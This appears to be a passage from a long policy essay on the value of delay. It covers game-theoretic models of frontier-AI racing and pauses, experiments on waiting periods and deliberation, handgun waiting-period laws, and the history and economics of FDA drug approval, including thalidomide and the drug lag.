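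The cancellation depends on the rival deploying regardless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes a game in which building costs 1 and lets a player take 10 from a rival who didn't build. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance that everyone loses 10. One player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
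| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, building is best whatever the rival does if the chance of ruin is below 45%, and never best if it is above 90%. In between, each player does best by copying the other, so either both build or neither does.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives a general threshold for a similar game. If winning is worth W and disaster means a loss of D, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Each side still has to be confident that the other will comply. Tan argues that an earlier model of this type describes a choice made before the race begins, and that a player already racing should expect the rival to keep going.

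Whether a pause can work depends on whether the rival would notice it and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop if its rival had already stopped, because it knows the other will follow. If detection is too slow, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They race forever in every equilibrium if each strongly suspects that its rival is the type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and only much faster detection makes it safe to go first.

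The same economists allow firms to slow down and speed up again in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. Disaster is possible only while the best system is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate, λ, and compare it with two cutoffs:

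| Danger of racing | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| λ > (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety; all-out racing is unstable |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms would prefer to keep pace, but a firm that slows down against a rival committed to racing only loses its lead. Above the higher cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier.

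Information about rivals is helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model but harmful in Armstrong's, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to punish a rival that speeds up. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing more only helps them decide how much to gamble. If companies keep new models hidden for a time L before releasing them, a firm that cheats can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, could shorten that hidden period.

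### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competitors to the single-company model of the previous section. Each company runs its own system, each system adds to a danger that would ruin them all, and an early arrival improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

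Nδ + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, δ is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much each month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry has at stake. With three companies this is 8.3%. A rule binding all three would be worth extending by a month for a reduction of only 0.25%, because the prize goes to one of them whatever the pace.

| Arrangement | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
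|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops its research, two race | 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When one company almost stops, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. Together, these changes achieve 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. About four-fifths of that comes from removing the restrained company's own third of the danger, and the rest comes from its rivals slowing down. This estimate assumes that each company's system is a separate source of danger, like the unrelated defects in the first table. If only the most advanced system were dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one company's restraint would probably achieve much less.

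The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed 18-month race. The order of the results is more informative than the figures. When the model is calibrated to a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%. Requiring safety work without limiting speed does less. If every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

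### How a pause could backfire

Computing power that accumulates during a pause could make progress jump afterward. In Gan's scenario, a company has 16 times as much computing power after two years and could resume research at four times the speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this to pauses that two sides agree on. The trailing side would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but under six after two years of compliance, so an agreement becomes easier to exploit the longer it lasts. A regulator could avoid the jump by limiting research computing after the pause, as in Gan's policy of following the original path a year late, but the limit would have to apply to rivals too.

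Grace discusses a related argument that rapid progress now makes later progress smoother. If companies build whatever they can as soon as they can, nobody can leap far ahead, and people have a more accurate idea of what AI can do. Another argument is that safety researchers learn most by working with systems close to the dangerous ones, so a company that can delay only for a limited time should save the delay for the end. Grace thinks each argument could go either way and does not try to settle them. Gan's comparison of early and late pauses supports saving the delay only under some assumptions.

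The most common objection is leakage. Careful companies, and countries where campaigners have influence, may slow down and leave less careful actors to build the first dangerous system. Grace replies with a model in which two players divide their effort between speed and safety. The opponent puts everything into speed, has somewhat worse values, and is certain to win if the first player puts everything into safety. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. In the model, the first player should still work only on safety, because half the benefit of that work reaches the opponent, and a fairly safe system built by the opponent is better than an unsafe one built by either. Without this sharing, the safety work would achieve nothing, because the player who did it would never be first.

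Grace argues that a delay of even a year or two matters because some of the world's eight billion people can use the time to work on the problem. Relations between countries and public opinion can also change in that time. Grace also responds to the worry that regulators don't understand AI well enough to slow it down, saying that slowing something down takes much less understanding than speeding it up, since badly designed rules slow things down all the time. That is true of the companies the rules reach, but it doesn't answer the objection about leakage, because a clumsy rule may slow only the companies that obey it.

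### When waiting alone still helps

A company or country with a large lead can wait without losing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that, for some combinations of catastrophic risk and capability gap, the leading country does best to pause even though the other keeps racing. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* also gives 12 months as the longest pause before the follower overtakes, but it assumes the one-year catch-up time, so it doesn't confirm the estimate. A lead is more useful if the leader pauses early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader whose capabilities are far ahead of safety knowledge keeps racing, because its existing system would stay dangerous throughout a long pause.

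Waiting alone is also more useful when there are few rivals. Suppose each rival in the worked example has a 10% chance of releasing during the company's wait, independently of the others. At p = 6%, waiting is better with one rival (r = 10%) or two (r = 19%), but releasing at once is better with three (r = 27%). In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe similarly rises with the number of companies racing, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four.

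If rivals advance mainly by copying, a leader that stops also slows them down. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* closes about a tenth of the gap each month by picking up what the leader already knows. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy and the follower relies more on its own research. Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, each company bears all the danger its research adds, and companies slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. What they publish also reaches foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

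Finally, a delay helps if it leads others to delay. Whether they do depends partly on money. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of N equal companies leads the others to slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times that amount. Grace is more hopeful, pointing out that many countries have avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of people without any explicit agreement, although these technologies might have made them more competitive. But no country expected to lose everything by being second to clone a person, whereas some governments and companies fear something like that about AI.

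## Experiments on waiting before a decision

The economic models above assume that a company already makes the best use of what it knows, so a wait that brings no new evidence is almost always wasted. People don't decide that well. Someone who has to wait may notice a mistake, think about consequences they had ignored, or calm down, even without learning a new fact. Several experiments have tested whether this happens.

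### Waiting periods and time pressure

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, paid 122 online workers $20 each to count zeros in tables during two one-hour work periods. Each worker chose how many tables to do in each period, and postponing work usually increased the total. In one version, the options ranged from doing 40 tables, all in the first period, to doing 60, all in the second. One group chose as soon as they saw the options, and another chose an hour after seeing them. Those who waited put 17% more tables in the first period, and the share of choices that put all the work there rose from 46% to 73%. The sample was small, so the 17% estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 3% to 31%.

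The waiting group also started work an hour later, which might have affected their choices. To check, the researchers made a third group wait an hour before showing them the options. This group chose almost exactly as the first group did, so waiting helped only people who knew their options while they waited. A fourth group chose at once, but for work that would begin an hour later. If the workers' only problem had been reluctance to start right away, this should have helped as much as waiting, but waiting had about four times the effect.

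Imas and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where participants could not use phones or talk to each other, and found an effect of 14%. After choosing, participants answered puzzles designed to catch hasty thinkers. Those who had waited scored no better, so waiting improved the decision they had been considering but did not make them more careful in general.

In the third experiment, 258 customers at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, received a coupon worth one bag of flour on the first day they could use it and one more bag for each day they held on to it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon immediately, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day first. This result is harder to interpret than the others, because customers with an immediate coupon were already in the store and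 everyone else had to come back. Among customers who did not cash in on the first possible day, those in the waiting group cashed in sooner, perhaps because people who resist an immediate coupon are unusually patient.

These stakes were low, and the researchers don't know how long a wait needs to be or whether it stops working when people face it repeatedly. A study of real debts partly addresses the problem of low stakes. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) examined 11,512 small, expensive loans from an online lender in Mexico. The lender paid out approved loans in batches at irregular times, so a borrower who just missed one batch waited about ten extra hours for the next. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, which makes the delay close to random. It cut defaults by 21%, from a rate of about 27%. Almost nobody cancelled a loan while waiting, so Burlando and colleagues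 think borrowers used the money more sensibly once it arrived. Slow loans in general had lower repayment rates, possibly because applications with mistakes took longer to process, so a simple comparison would have suggested that delay increases defaults.

Waiting may also calm people down. In an online experiment with 1,250 participants, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, let one player propose how to split ten euros. The other player could accept, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing, and could change that decision 24 hours later. When the euros were lottery tickets for €500 prizes, rejections of an 8–2 split fell from 27.7% to 20.5%, a drop of eight people out of 112. When they were cash, rejections fell only from 42.6% to 39.4%. Every player got the second chance a day later, so the experiment doesn't show whether some would have changed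 their minds if asked again after a minute. Accepting an unfair offer is more profitable than rejecting it, but whether it is a better decision is debatable.

Experiments on time pressure have a poor replication record. In 2012 David Rand and colleagues reported that people shared more money with a group when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten. They suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that deliberation makes them more selfish. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The hurried group gave 8.6 percentage points more than the delayed group in the original experiment, but 0.37 points less in the replication.

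The original analysis excluded people who broke the time limit. In the replication, 66% of the hurried group took too long. People who decide slowly tend to give less, so excluding them makes the hurried group more generous on average. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded them too, a gap of 10.4 points appeared. The dispute is not fully settled, because *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an experiment that got more people to obey the time limit and found more cooperation under time pressure. It also notes that none of the 12 earlier studies by groups unconnected with the original team had found this.

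The same bias could affect evidence about AI. Comparing companies that chose to delay a model with companies that didn't would partly measure how careful the companies already were.

### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a gun and taking it home. A fit of rage or a suicidal crisis may pass in that time, even though the buyer learns nothing new about guns. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimates the effect of these laws using every change in them since 1970. Studies of this kind compare the change in deaths in states that altered their laws with the change over the same years in states that did not. This accounts for permanent differences between states and for nationwide trends, but not for anything else that changed in the same states at the same time, such as policing.

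MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports an estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. That is about 750 deaths avoided a year under the existing laws, and another 910 would be avoided if every state had a waiting period. Gun suicides fell by up to 11%.

The federal Brady Act provided a second test. From 1994 to 1998, it imposed a wait of a few days on gun purchases in states that did not already meet its requirements. *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017) puts the fall in gun homicides at 17% again, and the fall in gun suicides at about 6%. But the act also required background checks, as MSN reported. These checks stop some people from buying a gun at all, so it is hard to attribute the falls to the wait alone.

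Later studies support the finding on suicide but disagree about its size. Arnold and Priestley (2025), reported in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found that gun suicides fell by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, found a fall of 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, and no sign that people switched to other methods. In an August 2025 draft of the same study, Hadah and Compta had put the overall fall at 0.5 per 100,000. Their estimate nearly doubled in nine months, so it depends a good deal on how researchers analyse the data.

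The homicide figure has less support. An earlier analysis by Griffin Edwards and others covered both homicide and suicide, but Imas and colleagues cite it only for a fall in gun suicides. We Are The Mighty's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026) reports that the latest review by RAND, a research organisation, lists waiting periods among the few gun laws that consistently show measurable effects.

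Arnold and Priestley also found leakage. Waiting periods had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, as one would expect if some buyers drive across the border to avoid the wait. The law still saved lives, because many people in a crisis will not drive 50 miles. Leakage would probably be worse under a waiting rule for AI companies, because a company that wants to avoid the rule is unlikely to be acting on an impulse that passes in a day, and it can afford lawyers and foreign data centres.

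### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll gives people information and other people to talk to, rather than time alone. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small moderated groups, let them question experts, and then repeat the survey. James Fishkin, a political scientist who runs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed the method. Organisers have used it more than 100 times in 28 countries.

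"America in One Room" brought together 523 registered voters from 47 states for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions as the participants without attending, according to the slides *How Polarized is America . . . Really?* by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that participants' policy views became much less polarised and that hostility between supporters of the two parties fell sharply.

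The change in opinions seems not to have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, says that participants were more likely to moderate their views in the short run, and asks readers why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". But Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote. They attribute these differences to the weekend having left participants more engaged in politics.

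If deliberation changes people's views only for a while, deliberating during a delay will influence the decision only if the decision follows soon afterwards. Citizens who attend a forum two years before a vote might still be better informed when they vote, but no longer hold the views they formed there.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has since used the method on AI. In October 2025, according to its report *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively. The Colorado group was so small that the poll could reliably detect only large shifts of opinion there.

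A second forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring approval before an agent completes an action. This requirement amounts to a short wait before a step that might be hard to undo. The account mentions no control group and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence that the discussion changed anyone's mind. Companies including Meta and Microsoft collaborated on the project, although academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

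### Time, information and discussion

The studies differ in what the people who waited or deliberated had that the comparison group lacked:

| Study | What the comparison group lacked |
|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues, laboratory | An hour alone with the options |
| Burlando and colleagues | About ten hours, often with family at home |
| Luca and colleagues | Several days, and under the Brady Act a background check |
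| America in One Room | Briefings, experts and moderated discussion |

The laboratory experiment is the clearest evidence that time can help by itself, since participants could not look anything up or consult anyone. The loan study is less clear. Married borrowers whose loans arrived the next day accounted for the effect, which suggests the delay may have worked because a spouse heard about the loan and had a say in how to spend it.

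America in One Room suggests that time alone did not cause the shift in participants' views. The control group had seen the same questions and had just as many days between its two surveys, but its views did not shift in the same way. The experiment can't show whether the briefings, the experts or the conversations mattered most, because everyone who attended got all of them.

These results suggest that a wait helps most when people already know their options and the consequences fall mainly on them. Political questions seem to need information and discussion as well. The timing of the information also matters. In Imas and colleagues' experiment, an hour's wait before people saw the options had no effect. A 90-day delay before a model's release would therefore do more good if it started when the test results reached the decision-makers than if the results arrived on day 89. Rules that make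 a parliament vote twice on the same text, and agency procedures that publish a draft before inviting comments, already give people the text before the wait begins.

### From individuals to institutions

Waiting can improve an impulsive choice a lot, but companies and agencies usually spend months on a major decision, so another month may add little thought. The exception is a hurried decision, such as a law passed in the week after a disaster or a model released early because a rival has just announced one. Gun purchases offer a parallel. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that, after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, gun sales rose less in states with waiting periods than elsewhere.

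The experiments also mostly measure whether waiting helps people serve their own interests. The workers who waited, for example, spared themselves extra work. A company that thinks longer may likewise get better at serving its own interests, but that does not protect outsiders if they would bear most of the harm. The 21-laboratory replication gives little reason to expect deliberation to make decision-makers more selfish, as Rand's original theory implied, and no reason to expect it to make them more generous.

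Finally, nobody in these experiments had reason to use the wait to influence the person deciding. The laboratory banned conversation, and the organisers of deliberative polls choose participants at random, use neutral moderators and have outsiders vet the materials. A legislature that delays a vote has none of these protections. Opponents can use the delay to lobby and build coalitions, as Bagley argues about federal agencies.

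The Colorado law from the October 2025 poll is an example. The legislature passed it in 2024, to take effect in February 2026. During a special session in 2025, legislators negotiated a compromise with consumer groups and the technology industry. Kiowa County Press reported that the industry turned against the compromise overnight, and legislators postponed the law instead. Government Technology gives the new date as 30 June 2026. An industry association called this an opportunity to write clearer and more practical rules. Perhaps it was, but the delay restricted only the state, and companies could keep using the systems that the law was meant to control.

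## Drug approval compared across countries and before and after 1962

Drug approval makes the company wait, unlike the postponement of Colorado's AI law. A new drug in the United States now goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The company looks for signs of poisoning, estimates a safe dose and sends the FDA a plan for human trials |
| Phase I | Researchers give the drug to about 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate |
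| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients take the drug, to see whether it seems to work |
| Phase III | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients take part in trials comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment |
| Review | FDA staff examine the results and decide whether the company may sell the drug |
| After sale | Doctors and companies report side effects, and the FDA can require warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal |

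Companies must provide "substantial evidence" that a drug is safe and effective. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) say this usually means at least two well-controlled Phase III studies. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that by the early 1970s, fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human trials reached the market.

Even large trials miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is only about a 14% chance that a trial giving the drug to 1,500 people will include even one case. Running the same trial for longer wouldn't help much because it would still have too few patients, so regulators also need reports from doctors after the drug goes on sale.

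### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the application, replied that the evidence of safety was inadequate, and each time the company resubmitted, the 60 days began again. After a letter in a British medical journal linked the drug to nerve damage, Kelsey asked for more data on the nerve damage and for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company could not supply. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children in the countries where it was sold.

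The delay did not protect every American. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that doctors had received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets under a research exemption that the FDA barely supervised. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten women who got it from American sources and used it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's agreement before testing it on people. The law also ended automatic approval after 60 days, so a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), point out that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring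 proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the American market, and the existing safety review had already done so. The new control over trials, however, would probably have reduced the loose distribution that harmed the ten American babies.

The new rules lengthened the wait for drug approval. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the FDA's average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. One company's application for a new drug had 430 pages in 1958, and its application for an anaesthetic in 1968 had about 72,000.

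### The visible error and the invisible one

A regulator can approve a bad drug or withhold a good one. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, and delaying a good drug is a temporary Type II error. Doctors may be able to identify patients harmed by an approved drug, but patients who die waiting for a drug appear to have died of the disease, and nobody can say which of them it would have saved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market group, calls the deaths caused by delay an "invisible graveyard".

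Politicians respond to the victims they can see. In 1974 FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Carpenter and Grimmer (2007) argue that regulators may avoid revisiting a risky decision because that would publicise a serious error. The damage to the agency's reputation may therefore be almost irreversible even if doctors can reverse the medical effects of an approval, which gives officials a reason of their own to wait even when patients have none.

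The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, by contrast, told senators that the drug industry's influence on the FDA was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. A government investigation in 1977 found that FDA leaders had improperly sidelined reviewers who were hard on companies. It concluded that they had done so because they themselves wanted faster approvals, and that industry did not control the agency. FDA staff told Seidman that a single sceptical official had blocked every new heart drug between 1968 and 1972. Another official could have applied the same law differently, so the statutory standard alone doesn't explain a wait that long.

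### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell used Britain as a comparison to estimate what Americans were missing. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared the drugs that reached each market between 1962 and 1971. The updated count in Wardell and Lasagna's book covers 180 drugs, 14 of which reached both countries in the same year.

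| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold only here by the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

Having more drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on each drug and surveyed specialists. British doctors thought many of the missing drugs important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. Wardell and Lasagna calculated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives during five years when a much safer type of sleeping pill was available in Britain but not approved in the United States. In New Zealand a drug of the safer type had taken a third of the market, so they inferred that a third of the deaths, about 1,200, were preventable. This assumes that American doctors would have switched as readily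 as those in New Zealand, and for the patients most at risk. Thalidomide had also been sold on the grounds that it was hard to take a fatal overdose.

Britain seemed to have lost little in exchange. It withdrew a few drugs that had never reached American pharmacies, including ibufenac, an arthritis drug that damaged the liver. But Wardell and Lasagna judged the total harm small compared with the harm from older medicines. In one North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, drugs caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved new or recent drugs.

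But Britain was also better at monitoring drugs after sale. Its safety committee had eighty part-time doctors following up reports of harm, while American doctors filed a quarter as many reports as Canadian ones in 1971. Because Britain had both a shorter wait and stronger monitoring, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of shortening the wait alone. Even the British system reacted late to a rise in asthma deaths in the 1960s linked to overuse of inhalers, and Australia had issued a warning three years earlier.

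Some of these losses also looked different later. Practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, had fewer effects on the lungs than the American alternative. In the mid-1970s its maker withdrew the tablets from general use because they had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. A tally made in 1971 would have included every year without practolol as a loss to Americans.

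In 1973 the FDA denied that Americans lacked any important drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman notes that this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA itself decided which drugs met that description. A year later the agency's head of drug review conceded that some foreign drugs offered modest gains, and said the legal standards made any lag inevitable. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain still led the United States by an average of 1.9 years.

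That lead has since disappeared. Mulcahy's *Comparing New Prescription Drug Availability and Launch Timing* examined 287 drugs launched between 2018 and 2022. The fastest of the other rich countries, Japan and Germany, got them on average about three and four quarters after the United States, respectively. Faster American reviews, the subject of the next section, are one possible reason, but launch dates also reflect companies' choices about where to sell. Researchers at the Brown University School of Public Health (2026) dispute that a shorter list of drugs abroad proves foreign regulators are slow, pointing to how companies handle drugs that add little to existing treatments. The same objection applies to Wardell's figures.

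### Peltzman's estimate of what the law cost

In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He modeled the number of new drugs in the earlier years as following the growth of demand for medicine, and used that model to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 without that year's amendments. He attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the amendments.

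The law might still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug as they learned about it, so he compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. It had barely changed, even for drugs from before 1962, which suggested that few had been wasted purchases. His annual estimates, as Seidman reports them, were:

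| Effect on consumers | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition, and so higher prices | Loss of about $50 million |

The net loss is $250–350 million a year. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired hearings on the subject, objected that sales do not measure medical value, because doctors often prescribe drugs that experts think they should rarely use. This is a serious objection to the first line of the table, since a drug can remain popular for four years without working. Nelson also demanded the name of one valuable drug that Americans lacked. This challenge was weaker, because Peltzman was mainly concerned with drugs that nobody had developed.

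Grabowski and colleagues made a more damaging criticism, that the fall in new drugs had other possible causes. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious everywhere, and advances in toxicology had made testing more expensive whether or not the law required it. Peltzman's method attributed the effects of all three to the FDA. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control because it had faced the same scientific problems and the same scandal under looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain.

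They estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise. They considered this conservative because British rules had also tightened in 1963 and some British companies were designing drugs for the American market. So the law probably caused part of the fall in innovation, rather than all of it as Peltzman claimed.

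Peltzman's estimate of the safety benefits was much less certain. He weighed an occasional disaster against delays to major advances, and calculated that a two-year delay in the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have led to 13,000 extra deaths. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children, so one disaster and one delayed breakthrough do harm on a similar scale. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often each happens, which nobody knew. Peltzman concluded that the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor blocked an extraordinary advance, but suggested that Americans would be better off accepting more risk of disaster in return for faster breakthroughs. The FDA replied that it could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, then asserted, without measuring either, that the benefits outweighed the costs.

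Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that patients who cannot get a new drug often turn to unproven treatments outside the FDA's control. Because of this leakage, patients can face danger during the wait as well as after it.

### How strict the test should be

Wardell and Peltzman asked whether the whole system was too strict, while Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked this for one disease at a time in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*. The usual test limits a useless drug's chance of passing a trial by luck to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Lowering this limit blocks more useless drugs but also rejects more drugs that work, unless the trial is made larger.

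An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the calculation. It measures harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, an average for the harm that medical treatment causes. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Trials also do harm, because volunteers may take a useless drug and each extra volunteer delays a good drug for everybody else. Assuming that a drug is as likely to work as not, the calculation finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. For a given trial size, the best pass mark is

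m/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/m

where m is the average score of a drug that works, c₁ is the cost of approving a useless drug and c₂ the cost of rejecting a good one. A useless drug scores zero on average. If the costs are equal, the pass mark is halfway between the two averages, and it falls as the disease gets deadlier.

The next table applies the 2015 figures to 100 useless and 100 effective drugs for each cancer, keeping the best trial size in both rows. Harm is the number of each type of error multiplied by how much that error harms each patient.

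| Disease and test | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, usual 2.5% test | 2.5 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best test (27.9%) | 27.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Prostate cancer, usual 2.5% test | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Prostate cancer, best test (1.2%) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

For pancreatic cancer, approving 25 more ineffective drugs is worthwhile because it also allows 18 more effective ones to be approved. For prostate cancer, a stricter test is slightly better. The 2019 article puts the optimal false-positive rate at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer trials and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer trials.

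FEE cited the 2015 paper in arguing that the FDA is far too conservative. The paper recommends a looser test for 20 of its 25 diseases but a stricter one for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. For 22 of the 25, it also recommends more patients per group than in a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug. Since larger trials generally take longer, its recommendations often mean a longer wait and a looser test.

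The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that rejecting an effective drug does harm equal to the full burden of the disease, even though the drug in the calculation has a small effect. If the drug would relieve only a tenth of that burden, the same formulas give a best limit of about 3.6%, close to the usual one, and the best trial grows from 1,027 to about 1,670 patients per group. The calculation also leaves out patients who give up a better treatment for a useless one. In the other direction, raising the drug's assumed chance of working from 50% to 60% raises the best limit from 27.9% to 51.2%.

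Regulators could replace the 50% with evidence from earlier trials. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with a trial's results. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the guidance's treatment of earlier evidence as information available before the study, although critics often see it as subjective belief.

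### Disasters that never happened

All these methods count only drugs that somebody tested or sold. No country's records include dangerous drugs that companies drop because they expect FDA scrutiny, or useful drugs that companies never develop because trials cost too much.

Rare disasters are also hard to detect by comparing countries over short periods. If looser rules led to a disaster on the scale of thalidomide once every 20 years on average, about 61% of decades would pass without one. Wardell's comparison covered ten years, so Britain's good record in that decade is weak evidence about such disasters, though it is reasonable evidence about ordinary side effects.

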